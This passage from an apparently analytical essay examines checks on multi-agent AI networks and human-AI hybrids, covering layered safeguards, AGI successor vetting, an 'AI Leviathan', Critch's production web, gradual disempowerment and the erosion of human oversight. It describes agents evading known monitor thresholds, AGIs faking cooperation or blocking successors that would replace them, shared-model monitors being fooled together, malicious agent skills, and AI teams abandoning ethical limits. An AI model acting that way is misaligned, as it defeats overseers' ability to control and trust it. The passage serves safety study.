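An audit works best when there is a known company to inspect. A network of agents with many owners is harder to check, since each agent might behave acceptably while the network does something dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one safeguard to be reliable enough for this, so they propose four layers of them.

The first layer is the design of the market in which agents hire one another. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner, and the market would keep a transaction record that nobody could secretly alter. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would pay a deposit and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or halt trading if activity rose suddenly.

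Each agent would also have to meet safety standards. It would have to resist manipulation by other agents, and authorised overseers would have to be able to stop both the agent and any work it had passed on to others. Otherwise, those other agents could finish its job after it was switched off.

In the third layer, several independent bodies of trained people, helped by AI, would monitor the whole network, investigate suspicious patterns and intervene. They would keep some of their triggers secret, because an agent that knew the limit on rapid transactions could stay just below it.

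Regulation forms the outer layer and includes legal liability, limits on how much power one group of agents can accumulate, and compulsory insurance. Insurers that have to pay for accidents have a financial reason to inspect agents carefully and charge more for risky ones.

In theory, this design does better on the five tests than any other here. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch transactions between agents but can't easily interpret what happens inside one system. This advantage would shrink if agents planned mostly in private or communicated in ways people couldn't understand.

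The layers also have to fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the failures are independent, only 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions will get past all four. But if 2% of dangerous actions exploit a weakness common to every layer, about 200 in 10,000 will get through, even though each layer still misses 10% overall. Such a weakness is quite possible, since the proposal relies on AI to judge completed work, filter malicious messages and watch for unusual behaviour. If the same few base models did all of this, an attacker who learned to fool one layer might fool several.

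Agents that run careful checks will be slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer reckless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge a higher price, but admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. They also want international standards, so that dangerous agents can't move to a more permissive market.

Somebody has to run the central parts of the system, and whoever controls the identities, the transaction record and the emergency stop could disable the safeguards or use them against rivals. Tomašev and colleagues worry about capture both by powerful people and by a patchwork AGI. They call for several independent overseers, which would help as long as the overseers could stop one another as well as the agents.

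### AI as a fourth power

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to apply checks and balances to society as a whole. They usually picture power as divided among people, the state and enterprises, and they add some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor". A system qualifies if others have to adapt their behaviour to it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. One of their examples is a fraud-detection program that leads a bank to freeze an account. They compare such systems to corporations, which courts treat as actors without believing that they have minds, and they don't claim that the systems are conscious or should have legal rights.

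Each of the four actors can limit the others. People can refuse to use an AI or strike against it. The state can ban it or require a kill switch. Enterprises can restrict the training data and capabilities of the AI systems they own.

The account is less convincing about how AI checks the state and people. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list misinformation and outpacing regulators as AI's "checks" on the state, and manipulating choices as a check on people. These are harmful forms of influence. A check in Madison's sense would be something like an AI that detects an unlawful order and can delay it until a court rules.

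AI is also probably not a separate power while companies own it, train it and can switch it off. In most disputes today, a company and its AI are on the same side. Treating them as two independent actors makes power look more divided than it is.

But the proposed institutions don't depend on the fourth actor, and several of them fit the five tests well. Oversight bodies with subpoena power could get information that a company wanted to withhold. Publicly owned AI would improve independence, because a government would not have to rent its auditor from a company it was auditing. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area, which would give authority to the people the system affects.

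Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also suggest that an AI's authority to make decisions should expire unless someone renews it. This is especially useful when officials have little motive to stop a harmful system, since stopping it normally means confronting its owner. With an expiry date, the system loses its authority if officials do nothing, and the owner has to make the case for renewing it.

Two British examples show how much public oversight depends on information. In 2020, the government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, and it marked down many from disadvantaged schools. Public anger forced ministers to return to teachers' assessments. In the second case, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. Claimants could not meaningfully contest these decisions, because the staff they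 dealt with relied on the same opaque results. The Department for Work and Pensions paused parts of the system only after public criticism in 2024. One likely reason for the difference is that the students all got their grades at once and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. A claimant under investigation would have struggled to tell a faulty algorithm from an ordinary delay.

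Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply but decisions stall. They want central bodies to be small and powerful, and local ones to work "at the speed of code". No committee of people can work that fast, so the fastest checks would have to be AI systems acting under rules people had already approved.

### When only AIs are fast enough

Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, imagines an extreme case in which AGIs improve so quickly that one generation replaces another in a fraction of a second. People couldn't inspect each new generation in that time, so the existing AGIs would have to do it.

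Carlson's plan uses a distributed ledger, a record such as a blockchain that is kept on many computers so that no single party can change it unnoticed. The current AGIs would control algorithms and other components that the next generation needed. Programs on the ledger would release these only after the AGIs agreed that their successors met the required ethical standards. With 500 competing AGIs, for example, Carlson thinks a dangerous version would be much less likely to get past all of them than to emerge from a single AGI.

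By default, the process would stop until it passed a test. Carlson compares this to cell division, in which a cell can't enter the next stage until it has passed tests for damage. If such a test fails to run, the process waits, whereas an alarm can fail without anyone noticing.

How well the AGIs screen a successor depends heavily on how many of them must approve it. Suppose each of the 500 has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe successor. If approval had to be unanimous, a safe successor would have less than a 1% chance of getting through. A two-thirds rule would almost always let it through. If each AGI also had an independent 20% chance of being fooled by an unsafe successor, the chance of two-thirds being fooled would be practically zero. But if whatever fooled one fooled them all, the chance would be 20%, the same as with a single AGI.

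A ledger can prove that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record was true to begin with. If the AGIs misjudge a successor's values, the ledger will preserve the mistake. It also can't constrain a laboratory that develops its own replacements for the missing components.

Carlson expects the AGIs to pass on good values out of self-interest. They might just as well use their votes to block any successor that could replace them, or to approve one that would benefit them but harm people. The plan works only if most of the AGIs are aligned at the start, and Carlson acknowledges that the safeguards may not solve the singleton problem.

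Under another proposal, the "AI Leviathan", AIs would police one another continuously. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a common power strong enough to protect them from each other. In the AI version, a coalition of cooperative AIs would act against any AI that harmed people or tried to seize power. Weaker members of small human groups sometimes join forces in the same way to restrain a bully.

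Such a coalition could pass the tests of information and speed, since its members would work as fast as the systems they watched. To have real authority, it would need more computing power and better defences than any group it might fight, so it would have to form before a hostile AI became strong. Its members would also have to cooperate when nobody was watching. An AI that only pretended to cooperate would have a good reason to join and wait for a chance to defect.

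Even AIs that sincerely cooperate with one another might not cooperate with people. They could find one another more useful to trade with, and those built on similar designs might favour each other. In that case, AIs responsible for policing would keep order among AIs but ignore crimes against humans.

A coalition able to defeat every rival would also be close to a singleton. It would need internal checks, such as members from different developers and a rule that no single group could order an attack. People would also have to keep some power over it, perhaps by controlling its electricity and chips. But the coalition could protect them from a fast attack only if it didn't have to wait for their permission each time.

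| Design | Independence | Information | Authority | Motive | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional alignment | Needs different models and owners | Good if auditors can demand records | Comes from law | Depends on how auditors are rewarded | Fast audits, slower courts |
| Four layers | Several overseers, but perhaps few base models | Good inside the market | Strong inside the market, weak outside | Deposits and insurance help | Automatic halts |
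| Four societal actors | Weak between AI and its owners | Subpoenas help | Local vetoes and central regulators | Expiry dates help | Mostly human speed |
| Release by consensus of AGIs | Poor if the AGIs are alike | Good records, uncertain judgement | Only over components they control | Uncertain | Very fast |
| AI Leviathan | Poor if members are alike | Good | Needs overwhelming power | Depends on members' alignment | Very fast |

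The designs that are fast enough for advanced AI depend most on AIs already being aligned, while those that rely more on people are slower. A combination might work better. AI monitors could be allowed to pause a system immediately, but not to punish anyone, delete anything or expand their own powers. People could then take longer to decide whether to restart it. A false alarm would cause a delay but little lasting harm, except where stopping is itself dangerous, as in a hospital or a power station.

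### Checks in late 2026

Today's checks are much more modest. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the closest thing to a thorough outside inspection of a laboratory. The investigators had good information, but they were only partly independent, because OpenAI could remove private details from their report. Their reputations gave them a motive to be thorough, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism.

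The investigation began too late, after the attack was over, and the investigators could publish their findings but could not order OpenAI to change anything. Outside evaluators placed permanently inside a laboratory could see problems sooner, but they would still need the power to delay a training run or a release, or a direct line to a regulator with that power.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so its authority is weak in the same way. A company that breaks its promise may lose customers or embarrass itself. That risk could be enough to make a company keep its promise when doing so is easy, but it is much less likely to be enough when a rival is about to release a better model.

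A legal duty to undergo audits, as in Illinois's audit law, is stronger because a company can't withdraw from it. But the hiring example shows that an audit requirement guarantees little by itself. Auditors need to see more than the documents the company selects, and someone must be able to stop a system that fails. Auditors are also less independent if the company chooses and pays them, as companies usually do with their financial auditors.

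Open networks of agents have even fewer checks. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose users run AI agents that can find and work with one another across the internet. Ruan used the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons to list 64 functions that a society of agents should have, and found public evidence for at most 19% of them. Most of what existed was technical infrastructure, with almost no active governance and no coordination between the parts.

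The exact percentage means little because it depends on Parsons's theory and Ruan's reading of public documents, and Ruan gives a range of 17% to 30%. The security failures are easier to interpret. One attack hit the platform's ecosystem with 1,184 malicious "skills", the add-ons that give agents new abilities. Anyone can publish a skill in the community registry without permission, which makes the network useful but removes an obvious place to inspect what enters it.

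Ruan argues that people should build institutions for these networks now, while the networks are still simple and their practices are easier to change. Early rules may not suit later agents well, but they would at least establish who can inspect an add-on and who can remove it.

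## Can a structure whose parts are aligned still work against human interests?

Most of the dangers discussed so far come from an actor with bad aims, such as a misaligned AI, an ambitious politician or a hostile government. But a structure can also harm people when everyone in it, human or AI, does more or less what they should, as ordinary committees and companies show.

### Decisions that no member supports

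In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group agent's judgements aren't simply those of its members. A voting rule alone can make them differ. Suppose a company launches a product only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and its three directors vote on each condition separately.

| | Safe? | Legal? | Profitable? | Should the company launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
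| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the company's rule |

All three directors oppose the launch, but the company goes ahead. If they had voted on the launch itself, they would have rejected it unanimously, but the company would then have had no consistent reasons to give a regulator or an investor who asked why. Replacing each director with an AI that perfectly represented that director's views would not change the result, which comes from how the company combines the votes.

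### When a group counts as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* offers a formal test of whether a group is a single agent. A group passes if modeling it as rationally pursuing one goal correctly predicts its behavior, whatever its members intend. A team without a leader could pass, and so could a market whose buyers and sellers want different things.

The test compares two causal models. The detailed one includes every member and what each is trying to achieve, while the simple one replaces them all with a single agent. A researcher changes something in the detailed model, such as one member's preferences, and works out what the group would then do. The researcher also translates that change into the terms of the simple model and works out what the single agent would do. The simple model is valid if the two predictions match for every change the translation covers:

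summary of the detailed model after a change = simple model after the translated change

The group is then an agent if it always responds to its circumstances in the way that best serves its goal. By this definition, a rock would count as an agent, because it could have a "goal" that every outcome satisfies equally well, so a non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least some circumstances. The paper proves that a group is not a non-trivial agent if every member sticks to a fixed policy whatever the others' policies are, and the simple model keeps all the information the group acts on.

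In a common design for learning programs, one part, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained only to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic is trained only to predict accurately. Neither is trained to maximise the reward itself, but together they behave like one agent that does. In the simple case the researchers analysed, an earlier method suggested that neither part had any incentive to manipulate its surroundings, although the whole system does. A safety inspector who approved the two parts separately would miss that incentive.

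The researchers also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. Citizens benefited from their country's pollution up to a point and suffered from the world's total. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming no change, this reduced the prediction error by 89% when countries adopted the median vote, but increased it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. Whether a country resembled a single agent therefore depended on its voting rules.

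### Well-behaved agents in a team

Researchers can also test directly whether AI agents that behave well alone still behave well together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 12 business tasks, sometimes as a single agent and sometimes as a team of agents with roles such as research director and cost analyst. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they measured ethics mainly by how well the results followed the company's published principles for its Claude models.

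In ten of the tasks, the AI had to write a business proposal. The researchers based these on real cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. In one, the AI had to propose how a regional bank could increase its profits, which the lender Countrywide had done through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the AI had to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more readers. The other selected hospital patients for sepsis treatment, which cost eight times as much as sending a patient home.

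With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals than the single agent but worse on ethics. The single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a seven-point scale. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing tasks more often, but it was still 2.27 points without the refusals. For a proposal to expand a social media business, the single agent scored 6.53 and the teams 3.41.

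Shen and colleagues found two main causes. First, agents working on narrow parts of a problem lost sight of ethical limits that applied to the whole. Second, when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, much as the attack on Hugging Face continued after one agent refused. Simple forms of review between agents did not eliminate these problems.

Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics, and a language model scored the proposals. People who rated 74 of the proposals blind found the same gap. The researchers don't claim that every model behaves this way, and Opus 4.1 is now an old model. The agents in their teams also cooperated for a single client. There is much less evidence on agents that work for competing owners. According to *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), studies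 of competition have mostly measured prices and transactions rather than what the agents tell one another.

One could object that the agents in these teams were never properly aligned. An agent that stops following its principles when given a small enough task may be aligned only in easy conditions. The same disagreement appears in a much-discussed exchange about whole economies.

### The production web

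The AI researcher Andrew Critch described in 2021 how companies might come to work against people without anyone intending it. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with technology companies selling AI software that can manage a business. Managers find it can do nearly all their work, and sometimes even the chief executive's. Companies without it fall behind, so more of them adopt it. To keep pace, boards eventually let the software make decisions without consulting them. Critch explained this step when readers questioned the story.

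Heavily automated companies can make deals faster, and they trade with one another more and more. Together they supply materials, land, construction and power, and they soon need nothing from companies outside this "production web". One company develops software that can also do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced most of the web's human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

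Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to track the companies' activity. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Since goods are cheap and plentiful, it is very hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed consumers. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. The companies keep producing, and eventually they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

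Critch told the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate to avoid being left behind. In this last version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. All three versions end the same way, and Critch concluded that competition to produce more drives the process, whoever carries out each step. He compared it to friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend catches up. Aligning or shutting down a single company might likewise make little difference.

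### Which manager makes the harmful decision?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked Critch which decision an aligned manager would get wrong. He argued that a company aligned with its shareholders would also automate, trade with the other companies and produce as efficiently as possible, but would then give the proceeds to its shareholders to spend as they wanted. Its AI chief executive would tell the board where things were heading long before drinking water ran short, and if it did run short, would try to secure some for the shareholders.

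Critch replied that the board would have given up such conversations. At first, the AI meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make that harder.

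Christiano did not accept that this AI was aligned. If it keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting away from what they really want, it has the fault that alignment research tries to remove. Critch saw alignment as a matter of degree and warned against treating "nearly perfect" as "perfect". For example, a system that loses 0.01% of its alignment at each step will have practically none left after a million steps. The warning is fair if the losses build up, but a system that was still mostly aligned would help its owners find and correct them.

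They also disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to look after people. Critch expected organisations that cared only about gaining resources to outcompete those with other aims. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He imagined an economy in which the average saver reinvests 99% of their income and one person reinvests only 95%. He estimated that this person's share would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the amount saved, the person would be nearly 7,000 times richer and their share would have fallen by closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

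Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that aligned AI advisers would warn their leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. Critch worried that each step away from human values might be too small to get those leaders to negotiate. He put the chance of human extinction this century through such a race between two or more cultures at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. These were his personal estimates, and he gave no calculation.

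Christiano's questions show that the story is missing a step. Competition and automation explain why companies stop consulting people, but not why they stop delivering what their owners want. For that to happen, the AI systems must also be poorly aligned, at least in the sense that they fail to warn their owners or to act on what the owners would say. Critch shows that competition can give owners a reason to accept AI that is less closely aligned than they would like, and that one careful company can't remove this pressure alone. He agreed with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah's suggestion that the story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and would become much less plausible if people greatly reduced either.

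Christiano's defence is also limited, because it covers only people who own something. A company could be perfectly aligned with its shareholders and still do nothing for anyone else.

### What happens to careful firms

Much of this disagreement depends on how much human oversight slows economic growth. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of an economy consists of firms that need a person's approval for major decisions and grow by 10% a year, while the other half consists of firms that don't need approval and grow by 15%. The first group's share of the economy would fall to 29% after 20 years and 10% after 50.

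After 50 years, the careful firms are 117 times their original size, so they have not failed in any ordinary sense. They have lost influence only because the other firms have grown to more than 1,000 times theirs. If the difference in growth were smaller, the careful firms would lose much less influence.

| Annual growth with human approval | Annual growth without it | Careful firms' share after 20 years | After 50 years |
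|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 29% | 10% |
| 14% | 15% | 46% | 39% |
| 14.9% | 15% | 50% | 49% |

The first row fits Critch's fears, and the last fits Christiano's expectations. Oversight might even cover its own cost if firms without it made expensive mistakes or lost customers' trust. Real growth rates also change over time, so the table is not a forecast.

A law that required human approval in every firm would remove the gap. Both groups would grow by 10% a year and each keep half of the economy. But after 20 years, the economy would be about 42% smaller than without the law, so governments would have a strong reason to repeal it. The law would also need strict enforcement. If firms with only 5% of the economy evaded it and grew by 15% a year, they would have about a third of the economy after 50 years.

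Competition can change AI systems as well as the market shares of the firms that use them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between competing messages, and the training reinforced the winners. Another model then checked the messages for problems such as false claims. These problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the two models had been told to be truthful.

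The largest increase was on social media, where one version of the Qwen model won about 57.5% of its contests against the untrained version. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But the Llama model also won more often on social media after training, even though its disinformation fell. One version of Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but gained almost no sales. The experiment shows that rewarding success can erode honesty without anyone choosing that result. It doesn't show how quickly this would happen to larger models in real markets, where lying can lose a company its customers.

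### Why societies serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems can't function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could function without people.

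In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Companies produce what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them get because companies need their work. If AI did the work, wages would disappear and companies would have less reason to produce for ordinary people. In the milder version of this future, people would become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher version, AI-run companies would outbid them for land, energy and other necessities.

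A would-be tyrant needs soldiers, but states also rely on officials and taxpayers. Officials can use discretion when they apply a harsh rule, and automating their offices would remove that restraint. A government that got its income from taxing AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Similarly, cultures that badly harmed their members have tended to die out, because ideas needed living people to spread them. AI systems could spread an ideology no matter how many of its human followers it ruined.

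Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can make each other worse instead of correcting each other. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. A remedy in one system can also weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people would have money, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

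Countries that live off oil offer a partial comparison. *Position* (2026) warns that governments may lose their reason to look after citizens and urges them to tax AI use before this happens. But it exaggerates the danger by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries are better evidence that a government can keep its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a government has another source of income.

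### Everyone, or almost everyone?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, contains the most detailed reply to this argument. If AI is aligned, people will still own the companies, data centres and land after wages disappear. They will receive the income from this property, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax them. Because the owners would have the money, they would also decide which films, books and ideas found a market.

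The notes acknowledge that most people could lose power this way but dispute that everyone would. With honest AI advisers, the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies, perhaps several dozen people, would know if they were about to lose control. They would have good reasons to cooperate to prevent it, and they would have time because the process is gradual. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

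This is a good argument as long as the people who formally hold power still make the decisions. The British government acts in the King's name, but the King makes almost none of its decisions. A chief executive might likewise sign whatever the company's AI recommended, and one who insisted on slowing down might be replaced by someone more cooperative. The AI might be aligned with the company as an institution rather than with the person in charge of it. Even if the argument is right, most people would still lose their influence, to a small group of owners instead of to machines.

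Giving every person an AI representative, as in one of Scott Alexander's proposals, might spread power more widely. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* objects that companies and states would have AI representatives too. In the essay's hypothetical example, people now have 60% of the world's influence, and companies and states have 20% each. If AI doubled people's influence but quadrupled that of companies and states, which can afford more computing power, people's share would fall to 43%, although each person could do more than before.

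People might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, they leave out strikes, political movements and other conflicts that could slow the spread of AI or change its direction. People also respond to what they expect, so fear of losing their influence could cause upheaval long before they lost it. Leaving out this resistance is a serious gap in any scenario where society slides into disaster unopposed. But resistance may fail, and it is more likely to succeed while employers and governments still need the people who are resisting.

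*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that dependence on AI is also not enough to make a loss of influence permanent, because people may still have a realistic way to regain it. Passengers depend completely on a pilot, but they can choose another airline next time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, for example, how many major company decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. People could use such figures to notice their influence shrinking while they could still do something about it.

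### Do human members make a structure safer?

Including people in a human-AI hybrid does not guarantee that it will keep serving human interests. Companies are a useful test because, until recently, people made all of their important decisions. Shen and colleagues based their consulting tasks on ten cases of conduct that regulators considered illegal, all by companies run and staffed by people. Tobacco companies had human managers, scientists and salespeople throughout their long campaign. Large organisations can divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless, and they can replace people who object.

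Bureaucracies provide similar evidence. Officials have carried out discriminatory laws and seizures of property, often by following correct procedure. But they have also used their discretion to soften many rules, and governments have had to worry that soldiers or police might refuse to act against their own communities. Most companies also do roughly what their shareholders want, or fewer people would buy shares. Human organisations can do terrible things, but they have always had to persuade enough people to take part, and they have tended to collapse if they could not meet those people's basic needs.

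The protection people provide therefore depends on how many of them an organisation needs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each person involved in a harmful plan has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. If the plan needs 50 people, there is a 64% chance that at least one will expose it. If AI reduces the number to five, the chance falls to about 10%. The organisation might still employ thousands of other people, but they would offer no protection if they didn't know about the plan and weren't needed to carry it out.

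The people inside a hybrid may also have different interests from those outside it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that human-AI teams will probably compete with workers before fully autonomous AI does. Members of a successful team would have a good income and a reason to defend the arrangement, even as it put others out of work. A hybrid could then be well aligned with its own members and still take influence away from everyone else.

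## Do people keep real control inside a hybrid?

The people inside a successful hybrid may not be in charge of it. An organisation can put a person at every step without their judgement affecting what the hybrid does, yet human judgement is what is supposed to make a hybrid safer than a machine acting alone.

### Four kinds of control

Someone who works with an AI may keep any of four kinds of control:

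- **Setting the goal.** The person decides what the work is for.
- **Choosing.** The person picks from several real options.
- **Vetoing.** The person can stop an action before it takes effect.
- **Understanding.** The person knows enough about the situation and the AI's work to set goals, choose and veto sensibly.

Suppose a city uses AI to match applicants with empty council flats. The supplier designed the system to keep flats from standing empty. It proposes one applicant for each flat, and a housing officer has to approve the match. She gets 240 matches in an eight-hour day, so she has two minutes for each, though a typical file is 30 pages long.

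The officer can veto any match. But she didn't set the goal, she never sees the other applicants, and she can't read enough of a file to judge whether the flat suits the person. If she rejects a match, the system proposes the next applicant on a list it ranked by the same goal. The city could still truthfully tell a court that a human had approved every match.

Giving up some control can be harmless. Someone who asks a travel program for the cheapest train to Glasgow gives up the choice of train, but still sets the goal and can easily check the price. Losing understanding is more serious, because without it people can't tell when to use a veto or whether the result serves their goal.

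### People as subcontractors

People can also work for an AI system without directing it, as when a patchwork AGI hires human experts only for narrow or physical tasks. The AI agents alone set this network's objectives, so Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense. One could object that it isn't really an artificial intelligence, since AI agents can do almost anything if a capable person fills the gaps.

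Suppose such a network is developing a new chemical compound. It pays a chemist in Leeds to test one reaction, a laboratory in Lyon to purify the product and a courier to deliver it. They all do skilled or necessary work, but none of them leads the network or knows what the compound is for. If one of them turns down the job, the network can hire somebody else. They could stop the project only if enough of them found out what it was for and refused together.

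Tomašev and colleagues want people to check agents' code, payments and outside messages before these affect the real world. That would give people a veto over the whole network. In a busy market, though, the checkers could easily end up in the housing officer's position.

### Following bad advice

Even people with enough time and full authority may follow an AI's mistakes. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were free to disagree, but their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

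Better AI can weaken human oversight by making people less careful. In another experiment in the review, recruiters with high-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI.

In the clinical data that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors mostly made the opposite mistake and rejected good advice. That isn't a sign of control either, because in both cases people had a choice but couldn't reliably tell good advice from bad.

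People may also lose understanding through lack of practice. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2025 study of doctors who performed colonoscopies. Before AI assistance became routine, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without AI. Critics replied that the two groups of patients differed, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that other measures of detection did not significantly decline.

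The evidence from aviation is stronger. Automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to follow the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A supervisor of AI would need those abilities. But new tools don't always weaken skills. In two reviews of classroom studies, students who used calculators got better at solving problems.

### Handing over personal decisions

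People who use AI in private life have no professional duty to check it, as doctors and pilots do with their machines. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values.

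Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Moderate and severe cases of all types together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner or relative, sent the message it wrote, and regretted it. Some of them said, "It wasn't me." These users had full formal control, since they could have ignored the advice or closed the window, but they had asked Claude to choose for them.

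In a separate set of rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe risks more often than average. They approved much less often when they had visibly acted against their own values, probably because many already regretted it. Training models to please users in the moment could therefore encourage users to hand over decisions. The researchers also tested a model that scores Claude's possible answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did little to change how often Claude took over people's judgement.

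The share of rated conversations that were risky grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or different people were leaving ratings. They also looked at each conversation on its own, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. The study is better evidence that some people willingly give up their judgement than of how much damage this does.

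### When the AI argues its case

An AI that needs someone's approval could try to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI or a human who tried to change their opinion on a policy or get them to give to charity.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, they moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also got people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while professional canvassers got an extra 7 pence.

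The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were poor at telling when their partner was making things up.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. This is reassuring about people's lasting beliefs, but an AI can get a plan approved even if it convinces the supervisor only briefly.

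These were survey participants discussing public policy, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. An engineer would know more about the code and could test it. But knowledge may not protect people much, because the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0).

### More work than people can review

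People may also lose control because they have too much to check. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double its engineers' output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review.

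The average developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, and adjusted for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, though they are more confident that AI raised output than they are in the size of the increase.

The number of changes more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers.

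| Share of all changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Almost all of the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments. People can read code carefully without commenting, but these reviewers had twice the workload and probably didn't read everything as carefully as before.

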